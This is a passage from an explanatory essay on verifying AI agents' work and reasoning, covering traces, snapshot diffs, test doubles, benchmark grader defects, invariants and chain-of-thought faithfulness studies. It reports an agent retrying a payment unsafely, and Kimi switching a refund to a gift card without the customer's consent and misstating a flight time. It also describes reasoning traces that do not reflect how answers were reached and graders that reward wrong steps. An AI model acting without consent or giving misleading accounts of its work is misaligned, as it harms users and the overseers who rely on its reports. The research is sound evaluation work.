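- In 11, it retried with the invalid key, which worked only if the first attempt had failed and gave 11 correct end states.
- In 19, it left the task unresolved.

Eleven of the 41 correct and completed end states came from retries that the model had no good reason to consider safe. The prompt was a stress test, and two other models in the study chose the valid key every time.

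### Running again, looking later and recording

Checks for nondeterministic programs often require many runs, but running `pay` 100 times would charge Ana at least 100 times. Record and replay avoids these repeated charges, but a replay never contacts the service, so it can't show what the service did.

The outside state may also have changed since the first run. A program that deletes a file succeeds the first time and fails the second, because the file is gone. Inspecting the outside state later, without running anything, can also mislead, because someone may have refunded Ana by then or the list of charges may be out of date.

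Some listings in Li's sandbox take up to three minutes to show a new entry. When a response was lost and agents checked the listing before resending, they still created duplicates in 13.4% of cases where the listing lagged, compared with 0.8% where it was current. A checker that relied on the same listing could make the same mistake. Li's grader avoids this by reading the ledger directly, after any delayed requests have gone through.

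Recording can itself cause changes. A tracer that saves its log in the folder under test adds a file to the state it is supposed to record. If `send_charge` waits two seconds for an answer that normally takes 1.9 seconds, the small delay a tracer adds could trigger the timeout and the second charge.

### Logging calls and requests

On Linux, a program opens files and sends network data by making requests to the operating system, known as system calls. The tool strace logs them. According to its manual page, *strace(1)*, each line contains the call's name, its arguments and its return value:

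`open("/foo/bar", O_RDONLY) = -1 ENOENT (No such file or directory)`

This line shows that the program tried to open a file for reading, but the file didn't exist. A checker can use a log like this to test claims such as "the program read the settings before it wrote the report" or "it never opened the password file". The log includes calls made inside compiled libraries, which a Python line tracer can't record.

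The default settings can mislead a checker, however. The tool shows only the first 32 bytes of a text, so two long requests can look identical if they differ only after that point. If the user filters calls by whether they succeeded, the log may list them in the order they finished instead of the order they started. The log also goes to the same place as the program's error messages unless the user names a file.

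System calls are usually the wrong place to check a payment, because programs encrypt payment requests before handing them to the operating system. It is better to log every field of each request before encryption. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. In Ana's case, two entries reading "charge requested" would confirm that the program made two requests, but not that they had the same amount and key. Even a complete log kept by the program can't show how many charges the payment service carried out.

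### Comparing snapshots

A tester who can read the outside state can save it before and after the run and compare the two saved versions. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method to grade agents on 224 tasks in copies of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Its software compares the database tables and lists every entry the agent added, deleted or changed.

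Each difference must match a change the task requires or involve a field the tester chose to ignore, such as a timestamp. The agent fails the task if there is any other difference, so an agent that deletes the right file but also renames a folder nobody mentioned scores zero. The nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 without documentation for the services.

Snapshots therefore make it possible to check claims that a log of selected calls can't settle, such as "nothing else in the calendar changed". But they don't record the order of changes or anything the program changed and then restored. If the service refunds Ana's second charge, her balance looks right, but Li still counts the charge as a duplicate. Reading a private file may leave no difference between the snapshots.

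Many benchmarks deliberately ignore the path an agent takes. *ClawsBench* (2026), for example, scores agents only on the resulting database state. The usual reason, given in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), is that several sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. An unusual path is not in itself an error, just as an unusual method is not an error in a word problem, but some paths break rules.

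### The right end state by the wrong steps

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow a written policy. Three models from 2025 attempted each task four times. For each attempt, GPT-5 read the whole transcript, including the tool calls, and judged whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed to do, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

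Here is the share of attempts that the benchmark counted as successes, and the share that also passed all six checks:

| Model | Shop: success | Shop: success and all checks | Airline: success | Airline: success and all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on end states but lower when the procedure also counted.

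In one airline case, a customer asked Kimi to put a refund on a travel certificate. The booking tool rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The final database matched what the benchmark expected, so Kimi got full marks. The database doesn't show the rejected call or Kimi's failure to ask, but a log of calls and messages shows both. Kimi also told the customer that a flight left at 5 pm, although the tool had returned 23:00. A step check could catch this error by comparing the stated time with the logged one.

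GPT-5 passed another task by accident. It refused several changes that the policy forbade and offered a new booking, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking. This left the database unchanged, as the benchmark required, whereas the agent would have scored zero if it had completed the permitted booking.

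The researchers read all 131 flagged successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 124. They read only flagged cases, so we don't know how many violations GPT-5 missed. The scoring also counts a misstated baggage rule the same as an unauthorised payment, so the percentages don't show how often an agent did something harmful.

An evaluation can cover both the end state and the procedure by using more than one kind of record. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call, resource access and message between components, and takes snapshots before and after the run. The system hides the grading rules from the agent until the run is over.

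### Disposable environments and stand-ins

If the program runs in a temporary copy of its environment, the tester can delete the copy afterwards and start again from the same state. The tester can then check claims such as "the program leaves the same files behind every time" by running the program repeatedly. Pysklo and colleagues create a fresh environment with the same starting data for each run.

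But deleting the copy doesn't recall an email or reverse a card payment. Pysklo and colleagues therefore intercept all network traffic and send it to local copies of the services, which act as stand-ins, or test doubles. *Test Double*, a book chapter on software testing, lists several reasons to use one, including avoiding the real component's undesirable side effects. *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) describes one kind, the mock object, which lets a tester verify a program's behaviour as well as its result. For `pay`, a tester could use a mock to check that any second request carries the same key as the first.

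A stand-in can also produce rare faults on demand. For example, a stand-in for a payment service can record a charge and then lose the response in every run, which a tester can't ask the real service to do. The tester can then read the stand-in's ledger to check the claim that a lost response never leads to a second charge.

### When the stand-in is wrong

Suppose the tester assumes that a timeout always means failure, and builds a stand-in that never records a charge when it times out. In every test, `pay` then charges Ana exactly once. The trace, the request log and the stand-in's ledger all agree, but the real service may still charge her twice. The ground truth in these tests is the tester's model of the service, so they show only that `pay` works if the real service behaves the same way.

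Pysklo and colleagues try to keep the two close. They describe a service as a function f that takes a request r and a state S and produces a new state and an answer. Their copy, f̂, should satisfy

f(r, S) = f̂(r, S)

for every request that the tasks need. To test this, they send the same requests to the real service and the copy and compare the structure of the answers, including the fields, data types and error codes. This is a useful check, but two answers can have the same structure while the databases behind them change differently. The copies also leave out effects that the agent can't see, such as notifications, so they can't be used to check a claim like "nobody got a message about the cancelled meeting".

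In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 simulated tools from four benchmarks and confirmed defects in seven. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records, an agent that tries to change a record receives a message that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't. The grader treats the success message as evidence. The published success rates for these tasks, which go up to 71.33%, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request. A claim that a patient's record now contains the new entry would be false in every run.

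A tool in another benchmark, tau2-bench, adds data to a customer's phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but that check was disabled in the code. Bellibatlu and colleagues built 1,120 test runs that added data to a suspended line. The grader gave them all full marks with the faulty tool and failed them all after the researchers repaired the tool. None of the benchmark's reference solutions uses the tool on a suspended line, so the defect may seldom affect real scores.

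*Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* moves further from the real service by replacing the database with a state that a language model infers from the transcript. If the transcript of `pay` contained only a timeout and a later "ok", the model would have to guess whether Ana had paid 40 or 80.

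## What a matching trace still does not establish

Even if a model's account of a run matches the trace on every value and branch, the program may be faulty, or it may work on this input and fail on another. A step in the account may be true without following from the steps before it, and the model may have reached its answer without using the steps at all. All of this applies even when the program runs the same way every time and changes nothing outside its own memory, the trace is complete, and the checker makes no mistakes.

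### A correct account of a faulty program

The function parallel_sort, which Thakur and colleagues publish as a worked example, passes its test. Given [-2, 3, -1, 0] and two threads, it returns [-2, -1, 0, 3]. Here is what it does with [5, 4, 3, 2, 1] and two threads, whatever the thread timing:

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Chunk size (5 divided by 2, rounded down) | 2 |
| Chunks | [5, 4], [3, 2], [1] |
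| Slots for sorted chunks, one per thread | [None, None] |
| Slots after both threads finish | [[4, 5], [2, 3]] |
| Joined list | [4, 5, 2, 3] |
| Returned list | [2, 3, 4, 5] |

The 1 is missing because the function makes three chunks but starts only two threads. No thread sorts the third chunk, and the function never joins it to the others.

The function splits n numbers among t threads in chunks of n/t, rounded down, and loses the remainder. The published test uses four numbers and two threads, which leave no remainder, so it can't expose the fault. With seven numbers and four threads, the function would lose three numbers. If there are fewer numbers than threads, the chunk size is 0 and Python stops with an error.

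Thakur and colleagues rank the tests a program passes by how much of its code they run, and keep one that runs much of it. This ranking doesn't help here, because the program runs the same lines on the four-number and five-number lists.

If an account gives every value in the table correctly, it passes a perfect step check. To find the fault in the function, a checker needs a specification, such as "the returned list is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input, each equally often". The list [2, 3, 4, 5] is in ascending order but lacks the input's 1, so a tester who specified only the order would approve the function. With the full specification, a checker can use the trace to see that the 1 is still in the chunks but missing from the joined list.

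### From one run to every input

Even when the specification is correct, a matching trace covers only the input that was run. Hasanov and colleagues criticise benchmarks that test a model on one input per program, because each input follows only one of the program's many paths. Explanations of programs often make claims about more than one path, such as "this loop always ends".

The 11-step trace of `find_peak` shows that its loop ended on [1, 3, 5, 4, 2], but does not establish that it ends on every input. For example, a faulty version in which line 5 sets `left` to `mid` instead of `mid + 1` ends on some inputs and not others. On [5, 4, 3, 2, 1], the numbers never rise, so line 5 never runs and the function correctly returns 0. On [1, 3, 5, 4, 2], `left` reaches 1 and `right` reaches 2. The midpoint is then 1 and the numbers are rising there, so line 5 sets `left` to 1 again and the loop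 repeats forever.

Waiting can't establish that a run never ends, since the tester has to stop recording at some point. But if a deterministic program without outside input returns to the same statement with exactly the same state, it will repeat the same steps forever, so a repeated state is enough to show that the run never ends. This test doesn't catch every endless run, because a program that counts its passes through a loop could run forever without repeating a state.

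Testers and mathematicians make claims about every run using *invariants*, conditions that hold whenever a run reaches a certain point. Zhong and colleagues use the word for constraints that must hold at every state of one piece of reasoning, but a claim about a program needs the condition to hold in every run. One invariant for find_peak is that left is never greater than right when line 2 runs. Four methods can support this invariant in different ways.

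**Invariant detection** proposes conditions from recorded runs. In the usual run, left and right are 0 and 4 when line 2 first runs, then 0 and 2, then 2 and 2. From these values, a tool such as Daikon could propose that left never exceeds right, but also that both are always even. A run on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] refutes the second condition for left, which rises to 3, and any list of four numbers refutes it for right, which starts at 3. The conditions that survive are still conjectures based on the inputs someone tried.

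**Property-based testing** checks a condition written by the tester against many generated inputs. If a tool such as Hypothesis finds an input that violates the condition, it tries to simplify that input. Here it would soon try the empty list, for which left is 0 and right is −1. The loop still ends immediately, but the invariant holds only for lists with at least one number.

The same method could test whether find_peak returns a peak whenever the list has one. The function fails on [1, 1, 1, 2], returning position 0 when the only peak is at position 3. It treats equal neighbours as if the list were falling, so it needs lists without them. For parallel_sort, the method would probably find the missing number within seconds. With two threads, parallel_sort loses a number from every list of odd length. If half the generated lists have odd lengths, the chance that none of ten lists reveals the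 fault is about 1 in 1,000.

**Symbolic execution** replaces the input with symbols and follows both directions of each branch, noting the conditions under which the program would go that way. If the list is a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, find_peak has only five paths:

| Conditions | Position returned |
|---|---|
| a₂ ≥ a₃, a₁ ≥ a₂, a₀ ≥ a₁ | 0 |
| a₂ ≥ a₃, a₁ ≥ a₂, a₀ < a₁ | 1 |
| a₂ ≥ a₃, a₁ < a₂ | 2 |
| a₂ < a₃, a₃ ≥ a₄ | 3 |
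| a₂ < a₃, a₃ < a₄ | 4 |

The usual run follows the path in the third row. Every list of five numbers belongs to exactly one row, so five paths cover infinitely many lists. On each path, a solver looks for numbers that satisfy the conditions and violate the invariant. If it finds none on any path, the invariant holds for all lists of five numbers. Lists of six need another search, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches. A program with 20 independent two-way branches in a row has over a million paths.

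**Proof** covers every length at once. For a list with at least one number, the argument is short:

1. At the start, left is 0 and right is at least 0, so the invariant holds.
2. The program enters the loop only if left is smaller than right. Line 3 rounds down, so mid is at least left and smaller than right.
3. Line 5 sets `left` to mid + 1, which is at most right. Line 6 sets `right` to mid, which is at least left. Either way, the invariant still holds when the run returns to line 2.

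Each pass also reduces the gap between left and right by at least 1. The gap starts at n − 1 for n numbers and never falls below 0, so the loop ends after at most n − 1 passes. The faulty version also satisfies the invariant, so no test of the invariant would expose the fault. The proof fails for that version because its line 5 can leave `left` unchanged, and then the gap doesn't shrink.

A proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks proofs mechanically, can confirm that an argument like this has no gaps, but not that it proves the right statement. Proving that the function always ends, for example, doesn't show that it returns the right answer, because a function that returned 0 for every list would also always end. A proof also depends on its assumptions about the language. Python's whole numbers can grow without limit, but in a language that limits their size, left + right may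 be too large to store, and step 2 then fails.

### True steps that do not follow

Thakur and colleagues' backward account of parallel_sort, mentioned earlier, goes wrong in more places than the final sort. The model starts from the output [-2, -1, 0, 3] and reverses the program's operations one at a time:

| Deduced step | True of the run? | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The joined list was [-2, 3, -1, 0] | yes | no, any order of these numbers sorts to the same output |
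| The sorted chunks were [-2, 3] and [-1, 0] | yes | no, four chunks of one number each could give the same joined list |
| The chunks were in that order before sorting | yes | no, [3, -2] also sorts to [-2, 3] |
| There were two threads, because 4 divided by the number of threads is 2 | yes | yes, given the chunks |

The function also returns this output with one or four threads. With two threads, it returns the same output for [-2, 3, -1, 0, 99], or with any other number in place of 99, because it drops leftover numbers. Infinitely many inputs therefore produce this output.

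The prompt encouraged the model to pass off the recorded input, which it had seen in the trace, as a deduction. The model had to avoid mentioning any input until the last step, yet the input it deduced had to match the recorded one. An account ending with a different but equally valid order would have failed, because the software compares the answer with the recorded input as text. Tang and colleagues avoid both problems because they accept any input that produces the right output and ask no step questions in this direction.

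A checker can test whether a step follows by treating it as a claim about every run. "The output is [-2, -1, 0, 3], so the joined list was [-2, 3, -1, 0]" implies that every run with this output has this joined list. Running the function on [3, 0, -1, -2] with two threads refutes that, because it produces the same output from the joined list [0, 3, -2, -1]. The original trace cannot expose the error, because the step is true of that run.

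VeryTrace, Zhong and colleagues' system, would make the gap in the first deduction easier to see because each deduction must name its premises, which here would be only the output and the program. But a language model would still check the deduction, and a catch-all rule called "direct deduction" allows steps that fit no other rule.

Training on backward accounts alone still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on CRUXEval's input prediction task from 47.5% to 61.2%. Training on forward accounts alone raised it to 59.8%, so the model learned little from the backward accounts that it couldn't learn by tracing programs in the normal direction.

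### True steps that did not produce the answer

The backward account presents an answer the model already had as if the model had deduced it. Jung and colleagues explicitly prompt a model to do something similar, giving it the execution trace and telling it to pretend that it is solving the question without one. The resulting steps may all be true, but they don't describe how the model that wrote them found the answer.

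It is harder to tell whether the steps matter when a model has no trace to copy from. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models on traces unrelated to the problem. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal, then adds that cell's neighbours to its list of cells to explore. Each trace records every cell the algorithm adds or finishes with.

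The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Some models learned from the correct trace and path for each maze. Others learned from the correct path but the trace of a different maze. A validator then replayed each trace the models wrote and rejected it if it contained a single illegal step, such as exploring a wall. These are the results on new mazes of the type each model was trained on:

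| Type of maze | Traces used in training | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loops | correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| No loops | swapped | 83.3% | 0% |
| Random walls, loops possible | correct | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Random walls, loops possible | swapped | 89.1% | 0% |

A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops, so writing a trace helped a lot even when the trace described the wrong maze. In a smaller experiment that swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first but recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The researchers infer that the traces have to be consistent rather than correct, and speculate that the extra text works like a longer prompt that makes the right answer more likely.

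They then rewarded the models for correct paths. The model trained on correct traces of mazes with random walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model trained on correct traces also improved on mazes without loops, and its traces stayed about 98% valid. Rewarding only answers can therefore make the steps less valid, but doesn't always do so.

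Valmeekam and colleagues describe a pronounced lack of correlation between correct answers and valid traces. The percentages in the table can't show this alone, because they leave out wrong answers, and 97.7% is high for such a strict test. The stronger result is that swapped traces worked as well as correct ones or better. But this doesn't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored what they wrote. The researchers claim only that such text need not have a meaning people can interpret.

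#### Changing a step and watching the answer

An intervention tests more directly whether an answer depends on a step. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, did this with execution traces that models wrote for CRUXEval functions. One of their examples is:

```python
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For f(3), the model writes that y is 4 and answers 8. The researchers change the 4 to 7, keep the function and input the same, and ask only for the final answer. A model that computes its answer from the written trace should now output 14.

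The test covered twelve open models, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave answers that agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but they agreed both before and after the edit in only 16%. The averages across all twelve models were 46% and 23%. Agreement between the steps and the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the steps.

Failing this test is not necessarily a fault, though. After the edit, the trace is wrong, and f(3) still returns 8. A model that checks the trace against the code and ignores the error does what most users would want. Somov and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by telling models to treat the trace as the ultimate truth, but Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 30%.

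When the models had to pass the trace to a tool that computed the answer from it, most of the gap disappeared. Overall, Somov and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the difficulty of the calculation, but on CRUXEval they take the same result as evidence that capable models bypass the trace and compute directly from the code. The result fits both explanations, because a model that only has to copy the trace doesn't do the calculation and has no chance to bypass the trace.

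Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervened inside the model instead of editing its text. Their problems are chains of lookups in lists of invented facts, where each answer is the starting point for the next lookup. While the model writes a step, the researchers replace its activations (the numbers it computes internally) with those from a run in which that step had a different result. If the final answer changes to the one implied by the different result, the step carried information used for the answer.

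In Qwen3-4B, the replacement had this effect for 76.9% of steps, compared with only about 11% of cases at a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 54.8%, and it fell from 68.4% on chains of two lookups to 29.7% on chains of six. Many written steps therefore do lead to the answer, at least in a task that is hard to shortcut.

Editing the text changed Qwen3-4B's answers in 88.2% of cases, and Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness. They may be right, but even replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time. Some of the difference between text editing and activation replacement may therefore come from replacements that didn't fully work.

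How much a step matters also depends on the problem. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into one step, removed the steps after it and had the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error explained little of this variation. Changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on a harder kind of arithmetic. As with the edited traces, a model that recovers may have ignored the step or detected the error. Jia and Mu used a model to judge these cases and found that changing its instructions could move the share it classified as silently ignoring the error from 4% to 89%.

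Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, a test that works even on models whose internals are closed. On school mathematics, removing a sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 8.8% of the time and o4-mini's 87.5% of the time. They describe reasoning as decorative when removals rarely change the answer, which is too strong, because the steps can be redundant rather than unused. An account of find_peak that loses the sentence "mid is 2" may still contain "so right becomes 2", which lets the reader recover the missing value.

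#### Which answers the studies count

Many studies measure faithfulness only on problems that the model solved. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out what this does to the result. Let C be 1 if the model's original answer is right, and let A be 1 if its answer changes correctly after someone edits a step. Counting only right answers changes the estimate by

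Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

where the covariance Cov(A, C) is positive if the two tend to occur together.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. It responds correctly to the edit in 60 of the 80 it solved and 5 of the 20 it got wrong, so its rate of correct responses is 65% over all problems and 75% over the solved ones. The formula gives the same 10-point difference: (0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80) / 0.80 = 0.10.

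Pan and Pan measured the effect on arithmetic problems, where a program can calculate the right answer after any edit. Counting only solved problems raised the estimate for all four models they tested, including by 7.4 points for GLM-5.3. Problems with more operations account for up to 43% of the increase, depending on the model, and the rest is unexplained.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used only correct runs in the required format, which left 224 of 250 problems for the larger model and 120 for the smaller one. Jia and Mu also started from correct answers. Both studies' figures may therefore be too high to describe the models' reasoning in general, though the direction and size of the effect depend on the task.

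### What true steps are good for anyway

An explanation, like a single value, can be useful however the model arrived at it. Learning that there were three chunks and only two threads helps someone find out why parallel_sort loses a number. If the trace confirms this, it doesn't matter whether the model traced the program or recognised a familiar bug. Similarly, readers can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the mathematician found it.

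This is a good defence of using step checks to check explanations, and it also justifies some of the trust people place in unchecked ones. If 190 of 200 accounts pass a reliable step check, we can expect roughly 95% of that model's accounts of similar programs to pass, even without knowing its internal process. But the estimate may not hold for longer or unfamiliar programs, and accounts that were faithful to that process might have helped us predict where the model would go wrong.

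The defence fails when someone reads the steps to learn *why* a model gave an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading hint in the prompt changes a model's answer while its chain of thought stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. According to the paper, a chain of thought can contain enough information to determine the answer even if the model doesn't rely on it. Each statement about the program in such a chain could match the trace, and a reader would still not learn that the hint decided the answer.

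Users can also make the answer depend on the steps. In the tool experiment by Somov and colleagues, the software calculated the answer from the trace the model passed to it. Correcting an error in such a trace changes the answer, whatever answer the model would have produced on its own.

### Other sound solutions

A sound solution to a word problem can also differ from the program's trace, as when a person spots the peak in a row of heights at a glance. That makes such solutions harder to grade. Suppose someone wants to divide 48 red beads and 18 blue ones among as many identical bags as possible, with none left over. The number of bags is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the largest number that divides both.

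The four programs that agreed in Thakur and colleagues' selection example calculate greatest common divisors. All four repeatedly take remainders, though one of them calls itself instead of using a loop. A person might do something else entirely:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Remainders | 48 ÷ 18 leaves 12; 18 ÷ 12 leaves 6; 12 ÷ 6 leaves 0; the answer is 6 |
| Prime factors | 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3; 18 = 2 × 3 × 3; they share 2 × 3 = 6 |
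| Trying numbers of bags | 18 doesn't divide 48; 9 doesn't either; 6 divides both |

The 12 appears only in the first solution. A grader that looked for 12 in every solution would mark the other two as incomplete, although both are sound. The grader would also give credit to someone who subtracted 18 from 48 twice, got 12, and wrongly concluded that there should be 12 bags.

A fairer checker would test each solution's own calculations, such as whether 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 is 48. It could also compare quantities that the problem determines. Every sound solution has to put 8 red beads and 3 blue ones in each bag, whatever method it uses. One that puts 7 red beads in each of 6 bags is wrong because 6 red beads are left over.
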